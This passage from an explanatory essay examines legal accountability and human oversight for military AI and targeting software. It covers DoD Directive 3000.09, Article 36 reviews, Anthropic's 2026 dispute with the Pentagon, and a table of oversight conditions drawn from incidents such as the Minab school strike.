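The debrief also changes who is to blame later. If the navy sends the gliders out again with the same orders and a second bluff leads to the loss of a submarine, it can't claim surprise. Trabucco and Larsen's duty to stop using a doubtful system would apply from the debrief onwards, even though the first bluff succeeded. If an advance control directive covered active sonar, responsibility would be clearer still, because the commander would have signed for that risk.

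The enemy submarine would be a lawful target if the two countries were at war. If it were lost in peacetime, Australia could be responsible for a serious wrong against another state, and could not excuse itself by saying that a machine had made the decision.

### Rules for weapons and rules for software

The Pentagon's main policy on military autonomy is Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ..." It does not require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though some are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend ships or bases against missiles. The weapons must also undergo realistic testing and a legal review.

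The directive excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons. Like the proposed ban on autonomous weapons, it would therefore probably cover Derwort's American system of 2029 but not the gliders or headquarters software. Maven proposes targets and other systems carry out the attack, so it seems to be outside the directive too, although its output can lead to far more deaths than one autonomous weapon.

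International law has a broader rule. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties, including Australia and Denmark, to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". States haven't agreed whether that includes decision-support software. Trabucco and Larsen discuss four tests proposed by the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska:

1. Could the software make it harder for the state to obey the law of war?
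2. Is it integral to military decisions?
3. Does it recommend something to act on, as opposed to only displaying information?
4. Is it meant to contribute, directly or indirectly, to harm on the battlefield?

Maven appears to meet all four. A program that schedules repairs would probably fail at least the last two. The gliders carry no weapons, but their software contributes at least indirectly to harm by herding a submarine into an ambush.

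Trabucco and Larsen are less convinced that a formal weapons review is necessary, because armed forces already test software before they buy it and could add a legal review to that process. They admit that much of the buying process is closed to the public. Either kind of review could work, but neither would have found the wrong entry for Minab, because reviewers examine a system's design and not every record that staff later put into it. Reviewers could, however, have required the software to show how old each record was. They would also have to repeat the review whenever a supplier replaced the model, because the earlier legal opinion may not apply to the new one.

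### International promises and a supplier's refusal

No treaty in force in December 2026 deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Negotiators working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had until its review conference in November to propose elements of an agreement, but their talks concerned weapons that select and engage targets and so did not cover most headquarters software.

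The non-binding promises are broader. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI in general, which more than 50 states have endorsed. They commit to training the people who use or approve AI to understand its limits, so that they are less prone to automation bias. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 states at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, supported a declaration that people remain responsible for AI-powered weapons, but the United States and China did not. If governments had kept the 2023 promise on training, some of Maven's users might have known that it didn't check for stale records. But the 2023 declaration has no inspectors or penalties, so other states can do little when one of them doesn't keep its promises.

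In 2026 Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, tried to limit how its Claude models were used. It told the Pentagon that they were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and also objected to their use for domestic surveillance. Crootof reports that the Pentagon then labelled the company's government model a supply-chain risk, which Crootof considers a punishment and a warning to other firms. Crootof finds Anthropic's admission about reliability credible because contractors normally have reason to praise their products, and because the US government protects them from liability for defects.

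An elected government can reasonably object to a private company deciding how it fights, and commanders need to know that their software will keep working during a war. But if a manufacturer has said that a system is unreliable for some task, an officer who uses it for that task anyway would find it hard to claim later that the failure was unforeseeable. Such statements therefore have legal value even when the government rejects the manufacturer's limit on use and finds another supplier.

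Crootof nevertheless calls companies an insufficient check, and the strike on the school in Minab supports this view. Anthropic's limit on weapons applied to systems that act without a person, but a person approved this strike. The Pentagon could have accepted the limit in full and still made the same mistake with the same software.

### What oversight needs in practice

Most of these legal tests depend on evidence about what a person saw, knew and could have done. In 2013 the British organisation Article 36 proposed that meaningful human control requires adequate information, a positive action by a person and accountability for the outcome. Trabucco and Larsen compare these conditions with the reports about Lavender. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each person takes a positive action, but they doubt that so short a review meets the purpose of the requirement.

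| Condition | What it means in practice | A failure it would have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A named approver | Before an attack, one identified person accepts the decision to use force | In 2003 an officer readied Patriot launchers without realising that this was the last human decision before they fired at an American jet |
| Logs | The system records the recommendation, the files people opened, the time they spent and the software version | Israel's army and its critics disagree about how carefully officers reviewed Lavender's output |
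| The age of the data | Each approval screen shows when someone last verified the target, and warnings carry over from other databases | The Minab entry still described a base years after the building had become a school |
| Time to refuse | Staff limit the number of targets to what they can review, unless an attack on them is under way | Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings to supply targets for the first day of the war |
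| Power to stop | Someone with current information can halt an attack, and crews practise obeying | USS Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire |
| An independent inquiry | People outside the responsible command collect the evidence and publish what they can | Central Command has held the Minab report since April |

Bo says that targeting platforms can already flag old data and prompt further checks, and that failing to set up these functions properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. The condition is therefore easy to meet, but it works only if the date on a record is the date of a real check. For example, if a clerk corrects the spelling of a site's name in 2025, the record may appear new although nobody has looked at the building since 2012.

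Naming an approver can make matters worse if the other conditions aren't met. If Rostova, the officer in the fictional drone alarm, fires and is wrong, investigators will find her name on the decision but may overlook the people who designed the 60-second countdown. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Logs offer some protection because they also record what the system showed the approver and how much time it allowed for the decision.

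The time a person has to refuse can't be the same for every task. An officer defending a ship from missiles may have only seconds, so the important approval comes earlier, when a commander switches on the automatic mode and sets its limits. That commander should then be the named approver. Urgency rarely justifies so little time when the targets are buildings on a prepared list.

The inquiry is the hardest condition to secure, because the government that may be at fault has to allow it. Just Security argues that a credible allegation is enough to create a duty to investigate, and that American military instructions already require an investigation. They don't require the military to publish the result. Because Israel had launched the war jointly with the United States, a group of UN experts also raised this duty with Israel in July 2026, in a letter released by the UN human rights office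 (OHCHR, 2026). An ally that shares target lists or software could make a published inquiry a condition of sharing them, which would give it some influence that neither the UN mission nor the families in Minab have had.
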